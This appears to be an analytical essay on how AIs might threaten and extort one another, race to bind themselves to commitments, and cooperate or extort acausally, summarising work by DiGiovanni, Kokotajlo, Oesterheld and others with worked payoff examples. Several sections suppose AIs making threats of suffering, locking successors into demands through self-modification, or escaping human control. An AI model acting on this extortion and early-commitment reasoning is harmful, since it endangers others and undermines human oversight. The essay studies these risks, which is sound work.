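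Threatening a target that refuses is not necessarily a mistake, even though the threatener ends up worse off than if it had left the target alone. As the earlier table showed, making threats can benefit the threatener on average even when most of them fail.

How much the objection matters depends on how common these threateners are. Suppose, as before, that a target would lose 10 by conceding and 50 if the threat were carried out. A share *s* of potential threateners have already bound themselves to threaten everyone, and the rest threaten only targets who would concede. By the same arithmetic, refusing is better if *s* is below 20%. If the target would instead lose 1,000 from the threatened harm, refusing would be better only if *s* were below 1%, so a target that cares intensely about suffering might find it very hard to maintain a policy of refusal. This calculation leaves out how the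 target's refusals affect what later threateners expect, which counts in favor of refusing.

One reply is that capable threateners would keep *s* small. They could read a target's code and see that it will refuse, or they might learn that most agents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni accepts that both possibilities are important, but notes that the same reasoning can apply to targets. If a threatener should back down on seeing that a target is committed to refusing, a target should give in on seeing that a threatener is committed to punishing. The argument therefore favors whichever side is less willing to back down, which need not be the target.

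It would help if the two sides reasoned so similarly that a target could treat its own refusal as settling what the threatener does. DiGiovanni finds this implausible for AIs in general. Two AIs could both aim to follow FDT and still model the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other or take different shortcuts. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and the best way to bargain depends on the opponent.

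A more promising reply is based on differences between threateners and targets. A commenter on Samin's post suggested that targets might cooperate with one another more easily than threateners competing for the same victims. The mechanical blackmail case gives this some support, since each additional refuser made blackmail less attractive. But the commenter thought other differences could favor threateners, and was not convinced that the differences, on balance, make threats a minor problem. DiGiovanni does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because more kinds of agents will accept fair ones, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall.

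### When both sides are updateless

Now suppose both agents are updateless and neither lets its policy depend on what it learns about the other's policy. The payoffs are the same as before, with the threatener's listed first.

| | Target would concede | Target would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener threatens and punishes refusal | 10, −10 | −1, −50 |
| Threatener makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

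The threatener most wants the top left cell, and the target wants any cell in the bottom row. DiGiovanni observes that two updateless agents in a conflict like this are essentially back to playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. The more each agent expects the other to yield, the more reason it has to be firm.

This can go wrong in the same way as the earlier threat between agents with mismatched beliefs. A threatener that expects enough targets to concede will threaten, a target that expects few threateners to ignore its policy will refuse, and they end up with −1 and −50. Both would have done better if their beliefs had matched, but updatelessness makes each agent stick to a policy based on what it believed before they met, and it doesn't bring those beliefs into line.

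Soto treats this as a general difficulty in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Yudkowsky replied to the post that updatelessness does not mean being afraid of information. An updateless agent can learn anything, since it will react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but thinks the trade-off remains. The past self still has to decide whether later actions should depend on what the agent learns about its opponent. If they do, the agent can back away from a disaster, but others may be able to exploit this. No rule settles the choice independently of the agent's beliefs, so updateless agents with different starting beliefs may adopt policies that clash.

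Another commenter proposed a compromise in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but updates on the results of its own calculations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. If it worked out that its opponent was certain to refuse, it would take that into account. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose out in some situations. The compromise would work best if every powerful agent adopted it. Soto's main worry is that this is unlikely, because an agent that ignores what it can work out about its opponents might profit at the expense of agents that take it into account.

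Superintelligent agents might solve the problem even though we can't, but better reasoning gives them new ways to get a slightly larger share as well as new ways to coordinate. Soto compares this to the board game Go, where improving makes it easier to beat a human but not to beat a copy of yourself. The agents' ability to coordinate could still improve faster than their ability to get a larger share. Soto thinks almost all deliberation by such agents is probably safe, because of their particular values and habits of thought. Being updateless is not itself a reason to expect few clashes between them, though there may be other good reasons.

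### Telling a threat from a trade

An agent that refused every conditional proposal would be very hard to extort, but it would also never trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that payoffs alone don't distinguish extortion from trade. Giving in to a threat, like completing a sale, leaves both sides better off than no deal, so the agent has to tell them apart by the baseline, which is what the other party would have done without the prospect of payment.

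Some warnings are easy to tell from threats. In the discussion of Samin's post, a commenter cautioned against ignoring "threats" such as a bank's promise to repossess your house unless you pay the mortgage. Samin agreed that this is not a threat in the relevant sense. The bank is giving a warning, like someone who tells a trespasser that they will call the police, so a borrower with a policy of never giving in to threats should still pay.

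Another commenter asked about a boulder rolling toward your car. You should obviously swerve, but then other agents have an incentive to look like boulders. They could make themselves incapable of modeling you, or send a representative who has no authority to change the terms. Samin's answer is to swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody set rolling because they expected people to swerve. That is a sensible test, but an AI may have little information about how its opponent came to be the way it is. For example, the AI described earlier, which runs simulations containing minds that suffer, may sincerely enjoy running them, but its designers may have given it this taste because a compassionate neighbor would offer it something to stop. If the neighbor wrongly concludes that the taste wasn't designed for extortion, it rewards extortion, and if it wrongly concludes that it was,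 it turns down a trade that would have prevented suffering.

The philosophers' dispute over which baseline counts also matters for AIs that refuse threats. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* thought it acceptable for a woman who really wants a divorce to let her husband pay her to stay, but regarded selling food to starving families as extortion if the seller ought to give it away. Two AIs that both refuse threats could still clash if they use different baselines, because one may think it is withholding its help until it gets fair terms while the other thinks it is being extorted.

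Even small disagreements about fairness can make deals fail under the rule from the ultimatum game. Suppose each player thinks it deserves $5.50 of the $10. The proposer offers $4.50, and the responder, who thinks the proposer should get only $4.50, accepts with a probability just below 4.5/5.5. About 18% of these deals fail. If each player thinks it deserves $6, a third of them fail. A failed deal in the ultimatum game only leaves both players with nothing, but between AIs it might lead to an executed threat. The players could reduce the failures by adjusting their ideas of fairness after each rejection, but a commenter on Samin's post pointed out that this might make them exploitable again.

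### Which parts deter threats

Updatelessness makes both punishment and refusal more reliable, so by itself it favors neither side. Much depends on which side can see the other's policy before choosing its own. If threateners can see targets' policies, firm refusal deters them and they carry out few threats. If only targets can see the other side's policy, a firm threatener gets concessions from those who would rather give in and punishes the rest. If neither side can, a firm threatener may face a target committed to refusing, and then carry out the threat.

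Correlation between agents' choices gives a clearer reason for restraint, at least for an agent that could become either a threatener or a target. In the earlier case where half of all targets concede, making a threat gains 4.5 on average. Receiving one loses 30 on average, because a target loses 10 if it concedes and 50 if it refuses. An EDT agent that regards its own threats as evidence that similar agents will threaten it should therefore refrain if making a threat raises its probability of receiving one by more than 15 percentage points. A CDT agent that expected no retaliation would ignore this evidence. An updateless agent could reach a similar conclusion to the EDT agent's by asking which policy would have looked best before it knew which role it would have.

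This restraint disappears if the agent is sure that nobody similar could threaten it, or if it judges policies only from a point when it already knew it was the stronger party. An AI that has just taken over its surroundings might be in that position. Its updatelessness would still give it a reason to punish refusal, but it would no longer have the acausal reason not to make threats. Developers who want an AI to refuse threats without making any would therefore have to give it a separate aversion to making them, since its decision theory won't reliably produce one.

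## Binding oneself too early: commitment races and harmful knowledge

An updateless threatener and an updateless target can clash because each settled its policy before learning about the other. Either could have waited, but Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* explains that agents have a reason not to, since one that binds itself early can often dictate terms to one that binds itself later.

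### Why agents would hurry

The simplest case is the game of Chicken. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other does best to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to throw out the wheel first, and if both do it at once, they crash. Kokotajlo expects races like this among agents that judge acts only by their expected consequences, because such an agent adapts to any commitment it knows about, including one made to exploit it.

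An agent moves first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier in time. Suppose a distant civilization bound itself a million years ago. An AI that has never thought about that civilization can still commit as if it were moving first, whereas an AI that has worked out what the civilization will do is under pressure to adapt. Thinking about the other side can therefore make an agent lose its lead, even if the two never communicate. Agents who can follow each other's reasoning also can't bluff, so Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining intensifies the pressure to commit early. Going updateless is attractive in such a race because it is like making a great many commitments at once.

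Commitments that seem purely defensive can also end badly. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. For one, bullying means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. For the other, it means demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

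For example, suppose A values every unit of a resource equally, while B has no use for more than half of it. The Nash solution gives them half each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds and B one third, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum. If A insists on two thirds and B insists on half, their demands add up to seven sixths of the resource. Both are then committed to fight, and each regards the other as the bully.

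Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI might commit too early, because recognizing the danger takes time and the AI has an incentive to commit before it has done so. All the agents would gain if everyone learned more first, but each one gains by committing before the others. An AI might therefore make some of its most important commitments while it still understands bargaining poorly.

Another objection is that people rarely threaten each other or get into ruinous fights, so we might expect the same of AIs. Kokotajlo replies that hardly anyone can bind themselves for life on a whim, whereas an AI could do so by altering its code. AIs may also find it easier to make their commitments credible, and some may be too powerful for their victims to retaliate against. These replies show only that AIs could get into commitment races, and Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is big.

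### Two demands for 60%

DiGiovanni's example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource depends on a delay. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so it has to decide without knowing whether the other has already acted. To see when locking in is worthwhile, let the resource be worth 100. Suppose that two AIs that both wait split it evenly, that an AI that waits will accept 40 from one that has locked in, and that if both lock in, they fight and get nothing. One AI's payoffs are then:

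| | Other locks in | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Lock in a demand for 60% | 0 | 60 |
| Wait | 40 | 50 |

If the other AI locks in with probability *q*, locking in yields an average of 60(1 − *q*) and waiting yields an average of 50 − 10*q*, so locking in is better when *q* is below 20%. If two AIs each think the other has a 10% chance of locking in, both will lock in and end up fighting.

A more destructive fight makes locking in less attractive. If the fight also destroys something worth 450 to each AI, the threshold drops from 20% to 2%. AIs with accurate estimates would therefore take fewer risks as the possible losses grew, which is somewhat reassuring about catastrophes. But an AI that has only just started thinking about its rivals could easily mistake a 5% chance for a 1% chance.

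Faster verification makes it less likely that both AIs commit themselves before either sees what the other has done, so there would be fewer fights. For the same reason, it makes committing first safer, which would give each AI a stronger incentive to commit early.

An obvious fix is for each AI to demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni points out that the AIs might reject this, because an AI known to be willing to withdraw its demand gives the other a reason to demand a lot. Suppose two AIs that are both willing to withdraw fall back to an even split. Against an AI that is willing to withdraw, an unconditional demand gets 60 without risking a fight, while willingness to withdraw gets 50. If both AIs reason this way, both make unconditional demands and get nothing. Willingness to withdraw has the same payoffs as waiting in the table, so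 the threshold is again 20%.

A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* found the same difficulty in the game of Chicken. If you yield to a program that always plays aggressively, your opponents will become that program. If you don't yield, you are effectively that program yourself, and two such programs get the worst outcome when they meet.

An AI would do better to withdraw only if the other side would also have withdrawn. It would then split evenly with AIs like itself and concede nothing to an unconditional demand, so nobody would gain by exploiting it. This works if the other side can see the condition before committing. If the other side has already committed, the two fight. A policy of never giving in to threats has the same weakness.

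The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) proposed that an agent should not simulate the other side until it has committed, so that the other side's commitments can't influence its own. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. Committing in ignorance protects an agent from manipulation, but it can also lead two AIs to demand a combined 120% of a resource. The author still thinks the proposal might keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into a disaster. This would be useful because agents with similar ideas of fairness may often miss agreement by only a little.

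### When learning makes a bargainer worse off

In *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, Chi Nguyen considers a case where Alice and Bob each have 100 coins and can agree to share whatever is left after a coin toss ruins one of them. If Alice finds out the result before agreeing, she will take the deal only if she is going to lose, so whenever she is willing, the deal is bad for Bob. If Bob knows that she has looked, he refuses. Alice's access to the result makes the deal impossible, and beforehand both would have preferred that she couldn't look.

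Normally Alice could still look in secret, because the deal is ruined only if Bob knows she looked. But in acausal cooperation each side acts on what it can work out about the other's reasoning, and Nguyen thinks it is very difficult to cheat like this without the other side knowing. Nguyen worries that people with access to advanced AI could make cooperation impossible by learning too much too quickly.

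Finnveden notes that an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) can influence only what it has not yet learned. Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy and reads the near-copy's choice before making its own. Its decision is then no longer evidence about that choice, so it defects whatever it has read. The near-copy expects this and defects too, and each gets 1 instead of 3. The first agent would have done better not to read the choice, or to commit beforehand to cooperating if the near-copy did, though the second option means committing before it learns, as agents do in a commitment race.

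A target that learns that a threatener has irrevocably bound itself to punish refusal has a new reason to concede. If the threatener knows that the target can't learn this, it has less reason to bind itself. A target might therefore choose to remain ignorant, but it would then also miss evidence that the threatener will punish refusal regardless of what the target knows.

Some people think true information never harms an agent that responds to it rationally. Nguyen finds this somewhat plausible but wouldn't bet on it. On Yudkowsky's view, an updateless Alice could safely look, provided Bob knew she would still share. But she would need a good policy for responding to whatever she might learn, and an AI in a hurry may not have one.

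An agent can also bind itself in a way that leaves it free to learn. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks what an EDT agent would turn itself into if it could. He argues that the new agent would try to benefit agents whose choices were correlated with the original agent's at the time of the change. It would not start cooperating with others merely because its own choices later became correlated with theirs. But it would still look for evidence about which agents' choices had been correlated with the original agent's at that time, and would change whom it helps accordingly.

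### Reconsidering an early commitment

A hurried agent may commit before it has thought of the possibilities that matter. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish this lack of awareness from ordinary uncertainty. For example, an AI may have given no probability to meeting a rival with an unfamiliar idea of fairness, because no such idea had occurred to it. When a closed-minded updateless agent learns of the possibility, it sticks to its plan. An open-minded one works out what probability it should have given the possibility at the outset, and switches to the policy that would have been best given that probability.

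Their example is a game of Chicken in which the other driver can predict Alice perfectly. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only the other driver swerves. She plans to always go straight, expecting the other driver to foresee this and swerve. Instead, the other driver goes straight, and Alice realizes for the first time that some drivers do this no matter what she does. Suppose she should have given such drivers a probability of *p* from the start. Then always going straight loses 10*p* on average, while a policy of swerving when the other goes straight loses 1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if *p* is above 10%, while a closed-minded Alice goes straight and may crash.

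An ordinary driver who can predict Alice can exploit this. By going straight, the driver makes her think of reckless drivers, and she swerves. Against a closed-minded Alice, the same driver would have swerved. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid such exploitation and also follow the policy that looks best by its revised beliefs. They describe an Alice who refuses to reconsider whenever doing so would make her exploitable, but she crashes into the reckless drivers. If half of all drivers are reckless, she loses 5 on average, while the open-minded Alice loses 1. Macé and colleagues prefer the open-minded Alice, even though others can sometimes exploit her. That seems right for preventing catastrophes, although each successful bluff rewards the bluffer.

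Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), on updateless decision theory (UDT), gives another reason to let agents revise their starting beliefs. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and the predictor therefore asks you for $100 every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid after tails. An updateless agent that started out giving heads a 50% chance never stops paying, even after years of knowing that the coin landed tails. Demski considers a rule under which an agent stays updateless about recent observations but gradually accepts older ones as settled, so that it eventually stops paying.

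Such a rule could reduce the harm from threats. If the updateless threatener in the earlier example fixed its policy when it was certain that half of all targets would concede, it will keep punishing no matter how many refuse. If it gradually accepts the evidence from those refusals, it will stop once it thinks that fewer than about 9% of targets will concede, its break-even point.

Neither proposal specifies which starting beliefs an agent should adopt when it reconsiders, so two open-minded AIs could still revise their beliefs differently and clash. An open-minded agent also may not stay that way. Macé and colleagues note that others may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. The agent would then have a reason to adopt a fixed policy, and the commitment race would start again.

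Soto doubts that open-mindedness removes the trade-off between adapting to others and being open to exploitation. A commenter replied that if an agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded would hurt it, giving up open-mindedness can be the right choice under open-minded updatelessness itself, and that expecting harm without such reasons would be arbitrary. This reply is a fair defense of open-mindedness as a standard of rational choice, but it gives less support for open-mindedness as a safeguard against war, because an AI that binds itself for good reasons still can't back down.

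### Teaching early AI systems about commitment races

An AI that studies acausal reasoning may learn why early commitments are advantageous before it learns why they are dangerous. When Kokotajlo first heard about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to make this binding. An AI that can edit its own code or build a successor might be able to make such a resolution binding. Finnveden worries that people, too, might make unwise commitments if they believe they are in a race. He suggests that it might be good to prevent early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent.

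In a note to the same essay, however, Finnveden suggests that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) could discourage premature commitments, which might be a reason to spread knowledge of it. A premature commitment is often a gamble on a better bargaining position at the risk of leaving everyone worse off, which is quite uncooperative.

The 60% example illustrates how correlation between agents could have this effect. Suppose an EDT agent thinks that if it waits, there is a 5% chance that the other AI locks in. Locking in is then better only if the chance that the other also locks in is below 17.5%. Between two AIs that reason alike, that chance could easily be higher. A causal decision theory (CDT) agent that puts the chance at 5% ignores the correlation and locks in.

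This restraint weakens as the correlation does, so it would do little to hold back an AI whose rival reasons very differently. It also requires the AI to follow the whole argument. Finnveden himself notes that careless thinking could increase premature commitments, and an AI that only partly understands acausal reasoning might see the advantage of moving first but miss that its own choice is evidence that others will do the same.

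Keeping acausal reasoning from early systems would leave much of the danger, because the two AIs that demand 60% need only ordinary strategic reasoning and a way to bind their successors. It might also be hard, since the main arguments are public and a capable AI could rediscover them. Nguyen suggests nearly the opposite, exposing AIs to acausal interactions and other difficult philosophical topics during training. Developers could then see how the AIs react before the AIs encounter these ideas in deployment, though Nguyen warns that this might make the AIs harder to control.

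Nguyen also proposes training AIs to recognize when there is little data on a question and to defer to humans. This could prevent some irreversible commitments if the AI thinks it has time to wait for an answer, but an AI that believes it is in a race will think that it would lose the lead by waiting. A misaligned AI that has already escaped human control would have little reason to ask, so any caution about binding itself would have to come from dispositions it acquired earlier.

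## Cooperation and extortion between agents that cannot communicate

Agents that never meet can race to commit themselves, but they may also be able to cooperate. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) sets out the most developed proposal for this, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). An AI that accepted ECL would have a reason to be generous to civilizations it can never reach, and perhaps a reason not to threaten them. But an AI that can work out how distant agents reason might be able to extort them, or give in when they extort it.

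### From twenty letters to a large universe

Oesterheld begins with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, who called this kind of cooperation "superrationality". Twenty people receive the same letter and have to answer C or D without talking to each other. Answering C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and answering D gives you $5. You get $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do. But each person gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D. According to the letter, the organizer chose the participants because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

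A CDT agent answers D. An EDT agent considers how much its answer reveals about the others' answers. If each of the others is more likely to answer C by some probability *d* when the agent does, the agent can expect an extra 38*d* dollars from them by answering C, so C is better when *d* is above 5/38, or about 13%. With a million other participants, the threshold would be 0.00025%, so a very weak correlation would be enough.

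A group this large needs a large universe. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, give three ways the universe could be large enough. Space may be infinite, cosmic inflation may have produced many universes, or the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics may be right, which would make our universe one of a vast number of branches. Only one of these has to be true. Most agents in such a universe may never have thought about ECL, but Oesterheld thinks this hardly matters. Even if 99.99% of them are uncorrelated with us, there might be a billion left. If our cooperation makes each of those 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

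ECL also requires an agent to care about what happens outside its own region, since distant civilizations have nothing to offer an AI that cares only about its own galaxy.

Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little of it remains. They could reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1, or build a happy and creative society that distant agents with other values would count as a gain of 100. Elsewhere, a lover of art lives in a world full of interesting things but also of wars and blood sports. She could relieve a lot of suffering while giving up very little. If the two reason alike, each can take their own generosity as evidence of the other's, and both get more of what they value.

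Oesterheld argues that every cooperator should maximize the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions, with weights that give each of them the same gain from the compromise. An agent therefore gives its own values no priority over anyone else's. In the simplest case, *n* agents make perfectly correlated choices. Each can produce an amount *u* for its own values, or an amount *v* for each of *k* cooperators picked at random. If they all choose the second option, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from any one choice. With *n* choices, it receives *kv* on average, so cooperating is better whenever *kv* is greater than *u*.

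Nobody has to repay the agent that helped them. Nguyen and Aldred describe three agents that reason alike:

- A can keep $1 or give B $4.
- B can keep $1 or give C $5.
- C can keep $2 or give A $7.

A cannot help C, the only agent that can help A. But if A sees its choice as between keeping and giving, then giving is evidence that C gives too, and A can expect $7 instead of $1.

In their companion Q&A, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred distinguish ECL from acausal trade in the narrow sense, where each side helps the other on the condition that it gets something back, and the two may try to simulate each other. ECL requires only that the agents' decisions are correlated. This difference matters because threats are always conditional, and an AI could practice ECL without modeling any particular distant agent or responding to its demands.

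### A toy model with a million agents

Nguyen and Aldred illustrate the argument with a toy model of 1,000,000 agents. Of these, 10,000 (including you) share your values, and the other 990,000 want things you are indifferent to, such as paperclips. Each agent can defect, which produces $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate, which produces $3 worth of value spread evenly over the values of all million agents. Your choice raises by 0.002 the probability that each agent with your values chooses the same way, and by 0.001 the probability that each of the others does. The table shows how much each choice adds, on average, to what you value.

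| Source | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Your own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| The 9,999 others who share your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| The 990,000 with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | about $21 | about $30 |

Almost all of the value of cooperating comes from what other agents do. Cooperating leads agents with your values to spend most of their effort on other agents' goals, which is a loss to you, but it also leads the much larger group with other values to spend a little of their effort on yours.

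Which choice is better depends mainly on the ratio between the two probabilities. Halving both would hardly change the comparison, because the total for each choice would also fall by about half. If the probability for agents with your values stays at 0.002, cooperating is better as long as the probability for the others is above about 0.0007, or roughly a third as large.

Nobody knows the real ratio. Finnveden guesses that a person's decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same values. At 10%, cooperating in the toy model yields about $7, while defecting still yields $21. Cooperation would then be worthwhile only if it produced nearly $10 of value instead of $3. According to the companion piece, Oesterheld is more optimistic and thinks acting on ECL is about as valuable as ignoring it and having 1.5 to 5 times the resources.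 The toy model's ratio of $30 to $21 is just below that range.

Nguyen and Aldred also point out that the model overlooks small groups. Cooperators spread their help evenly across agents, so a value system with very few supporters gets almost nothing, and those supporters would do better to defect. ECL therefore gives agents with rare values the weakest reasons for restraint, and a misaligned AI could easily have rare values.

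### Why ECL might reduce threats

Oesterheld argues that if we give up opportunities to exploit other value systems, agents who think like us but have other values are more likely to do the same. Threats are an obvious and wasteful form of exploitation. In the earlier case where half of all targets concede, a threat gains the threatener 4.5 on average and leaves the target 30 worse off. An AI that gave both sides' values equal weight would count this as a net loss of 25.5 and wouldn't make the threat.

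A weight of 15% on the target's losses, rather than equal weight, is enough to cancel the threatener's gain, though at Finnveden's 10% the threat would still be slightly worthwhile. If the threatened harm is 500 instead of 50 and half of the targets still refuse, their average loss is 255, and a weight of less than 2% cancels the gain. So ECL would most discourage the threats that cause the most harm.

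Acausal cooperation might also restrain an AI that has nothing to fear from its neighbors, but only if the AI cares about what happens in regions of the universe it will never see. AIs that dominate those regions can harm what it values there, and it can harm what they value here. By refraining from such harm, it gets evidence that they refrain too.

Restraint might also make some agents more likely to threaten, if their choices tend to be the opposite of ours. Oesterheld doubts that this matters much. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same, so the agents in a large group can't all be opposites of one another. If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the average covariance between pairs of agents can be as high as 1/4, but among *n* agents it can't fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is practically zero for a million agents.

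A more serious limitation is that ECL gives agents a reason to benefit only others who also practice it. In a discussion of a related proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter noted that ECL excludes anyone who tries to exploit it. This removes the incentive to free-ride, but it also leaves outsiders unprotected. Unless its values or the compromise give outsiders some weight, an ECL agent has no special reason to avoid threatening a civilization that has never considered the idea, or an AI that follows CDT.

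The compromise might protect some of them indirectly by giving weight to their suffering. Finnveden notes that, on some views of ethics, a good future has to get many complex and specifically human things right, while suffering is bad by itself. If so, many more aliens may share our concern about suffering than share our idea of a good future. A goal counts in proportion to the number of agents who share it, weighted by their power, multiplied by their average correlation with us. If ten times as many agents share our aversion to suffering, but their average correlation with us is half as strong, ECL makes work against suffering five times as valuable as otherwise. An AI that followed such a compromise would count the suffering from an executed threat as a loss to itself, whoever the target was.

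Finnveden says this is the implication of ECL he has thought about least. If aversion to suffering is the most widely shared value in the universe, then threats of suffering would work on more agents than any other threat. A threatener that knows little about its targets can still guess that they dislike suffering, even if it can't guess which art or institutions they treasure. A single act of cruelty would be bad to every agent that cares about suffering wherever it occurs, so threatening one could target all of them at once. Widespread compassion would make more agents unwilling to issue such threats, but those that remained willing would have more targets.

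### What acausal extortion requires

In acausal extortion, the threatener and the target never interact, and each knows of the other only through reasoning or simulation. It is much harder to make work than ordinary extortion.

The threatener has to predict how the target, or at least that kind of target, would respond. The target has to work out what the threatener would do and change its behavior as a result. If the target never thinks of this threatener, or does but carries on as before, the threat achieves nothing.

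The threatener also needs a reason to carry out harm that the target will never observe. It would rather have the target believe the threat while it uses its resources for something else. Updateless agents may follow through anyway, but as with ordinary threats, this is only worthwhile if targets that correctly predict it make enough extra concessions.

With the earlier gain of 10 and loss of 1, about 9% of targets would have to make such informed concessions for the threatener to break even, so acausal extortion looks unlikely to be worthwhile. But the share needed is tiny if the threatener loses almost nothing by carrying out the threat.

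Humans seem to be very poor targets. To make a conditional deal with a distant AI, a person would have to model it well enough to know what it would do, and vaguely imagining a powerful AI isn't enough. The person would be just as afraid whether or not the AI followed through, so the AI has no reason to do so. Reading about a decision theory also doesn't turn a person into the type of agent it describes. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim Buhler argues that even two versions of the same person on different days may not make correlated decisions, because mood and chance influence how people respond to evidence. And if someone can imagine an AI making a demand, they can also imagine one demanding the opposite, and they can't tell which is more likely to exist.

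Some people have found acausal trade distressing to think about. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) blames this on how others have presented it, especially their habit of dwelling on the worst imaginable trades. Critch, who has proved theorems about when acausal trade is feasible, believes that people who think about it clearly will see no great danger in merely knowing about it.

### Would acausal reasoning make an AI a better target?

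These reassurances rest mostly on human limitations, so they may not hold once advanced AIs exist, aligned or not. An AI might be able to model distant agents in detail. Its own behavior might also be easier to predict than a human's, since it could follow one decision procedure consistently and a distant civilization might have built something similar. Extortion between two such AIs could be feasible even if extortion of humans is not. Comparable reassurance about AIs would require answers to open questions in decision theory.

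An AI's decision theory makes a large difference to whether acausal extortion works on it. A CDT agent that is certain it can't affect a distant threatener sees no point in conceding, though it could still respond if it suspected that it was inside the threatener's simulation. With the earlier payoffs, where conceding loses the target 10 and the threatened harm loses it 50, an EDT agent would concede if doing so lowered its estimate of the chance of harm by more than 20 percentage points. Teaching an AI to reason like an EDT agent therefore exposes it to a kind of threat that it would otherwise have ignored.

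An EDT agent may also have a reason to refuse, because its refusal is evidence that similar targets refuse, which would make threats less attractive. As in ordinary extortion, though, refusing doesn't help against threateners that have already committed to their threats. A CDT agent gets the benefit of refusing without having to reason correctly about any of this.

Threats can enter ECL through the compromise itself, so teaching an AI the generosity of ECL without teaching it to respond to conditional demands might not keep them out. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which agents are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances and must choose one of many possible compromises. Bargainers usually measure their gains against what would happen without a deal, and one of them may be able to make that outcome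 worse for the other.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of value, and both would get nothing without a deal. Under a rule that gives both the same gain, such as Oesterheld's, each gets 50. Now suppose A has a policy of harming B if they fail to agree, which would leave A at −1 and B at −50. The equal-gain split is now 74.5 for A and 25.5 for B, since each is then 75.5 better off than without a deal. If B just computes the fair compromise from this starting point, it gives in to extortion without noticing the threat.

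B can avoid this by using a baseline that leaves out anything A would do only to improve its bargaining position. Choosing that baseline is the same problem as telling a threat from a trade, but B must solve it for agents it knows only by inference. According to the companion piece, distant agents may disagree even about what counts as doing nothing. An AI trained to compromise generously but not to examine the baseline could be very vulnerable to extortion.

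A commenter on the companion piece opposed giving AIs any human-specified decision theory, because the field has too many open problems for us to solve in time. The commenter would prefer to make AIs philosophically competent and let them settle decision theory before they make highly consequential decisions about ECL. This seems safer than training an AI to follow today's best guess. It still leaves a dangerous period when an AI understands enough to respond to distant threats but not enough to respond well. Philosophical competence would also help an AI with bad goals extort others.

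### Norms among many civilizations

Critch thinks it is a mistake to focus on deals between two distant parties. If civilization A simulates B while B simulates A, the simulations never end. Arguments or proofs about what the other side would do are much shorter and need not go on forever. An agent that wants something from distant civilizations would do better to produce what a great many of them value than to look for one trading partner.

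The claim about proofs rests on results in logic, one of which, Payor's lemma, is short enough to follow here. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in some group follows a norm, and write □*x* for "there is a proof of *x*". Suppose the members follow the norm whenever they can prove that a proof of *x* would guarantee *x*. In symbols, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. It follows that they do follow the norm:

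1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true as well, by ordinary logic.
2. So if there is a proof of *x*, there is also a proof of □*x* → *x*. In symbols, □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
3. Combining this with the supposition gives □*x* → *x*.
4. The first three steps are a proof of □*x* → *x*, so □(□*x* → *x*) is true.
5. By the supposition, *x* is true.

Each member relies on the others' reasoning, but nobody has to simulate anyone, and the argument ends after a few lines.

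Critch infers that civilizations could settle on shared norms by reasoning about what most of them would endorse, much as moral philosophers try to. Respect for boundaries seems a likely candidate, and would require a civilization to get another's consent before entering its territory or interfering with its affairs. Critch also mentions embargoes, in which civilizations refuse certain kinds of trade to support a norm.

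Other agents could deter extortion with an embargo, in which they refuse to trade with extortionists. If an agent would gain 4.5 on average from a threat but lose more than that by being excluded from trade, it has a reason not to make the threat. The embargo does not count as a threat here if the other agents only withhold help, because the extortionist is then no worse off than if those agents had never existed. But they have to be able to predict who would extort. They also have to be able to supply something the extortionist wants, so an AI whose values concern only its own region would lose nothing from an embargo.

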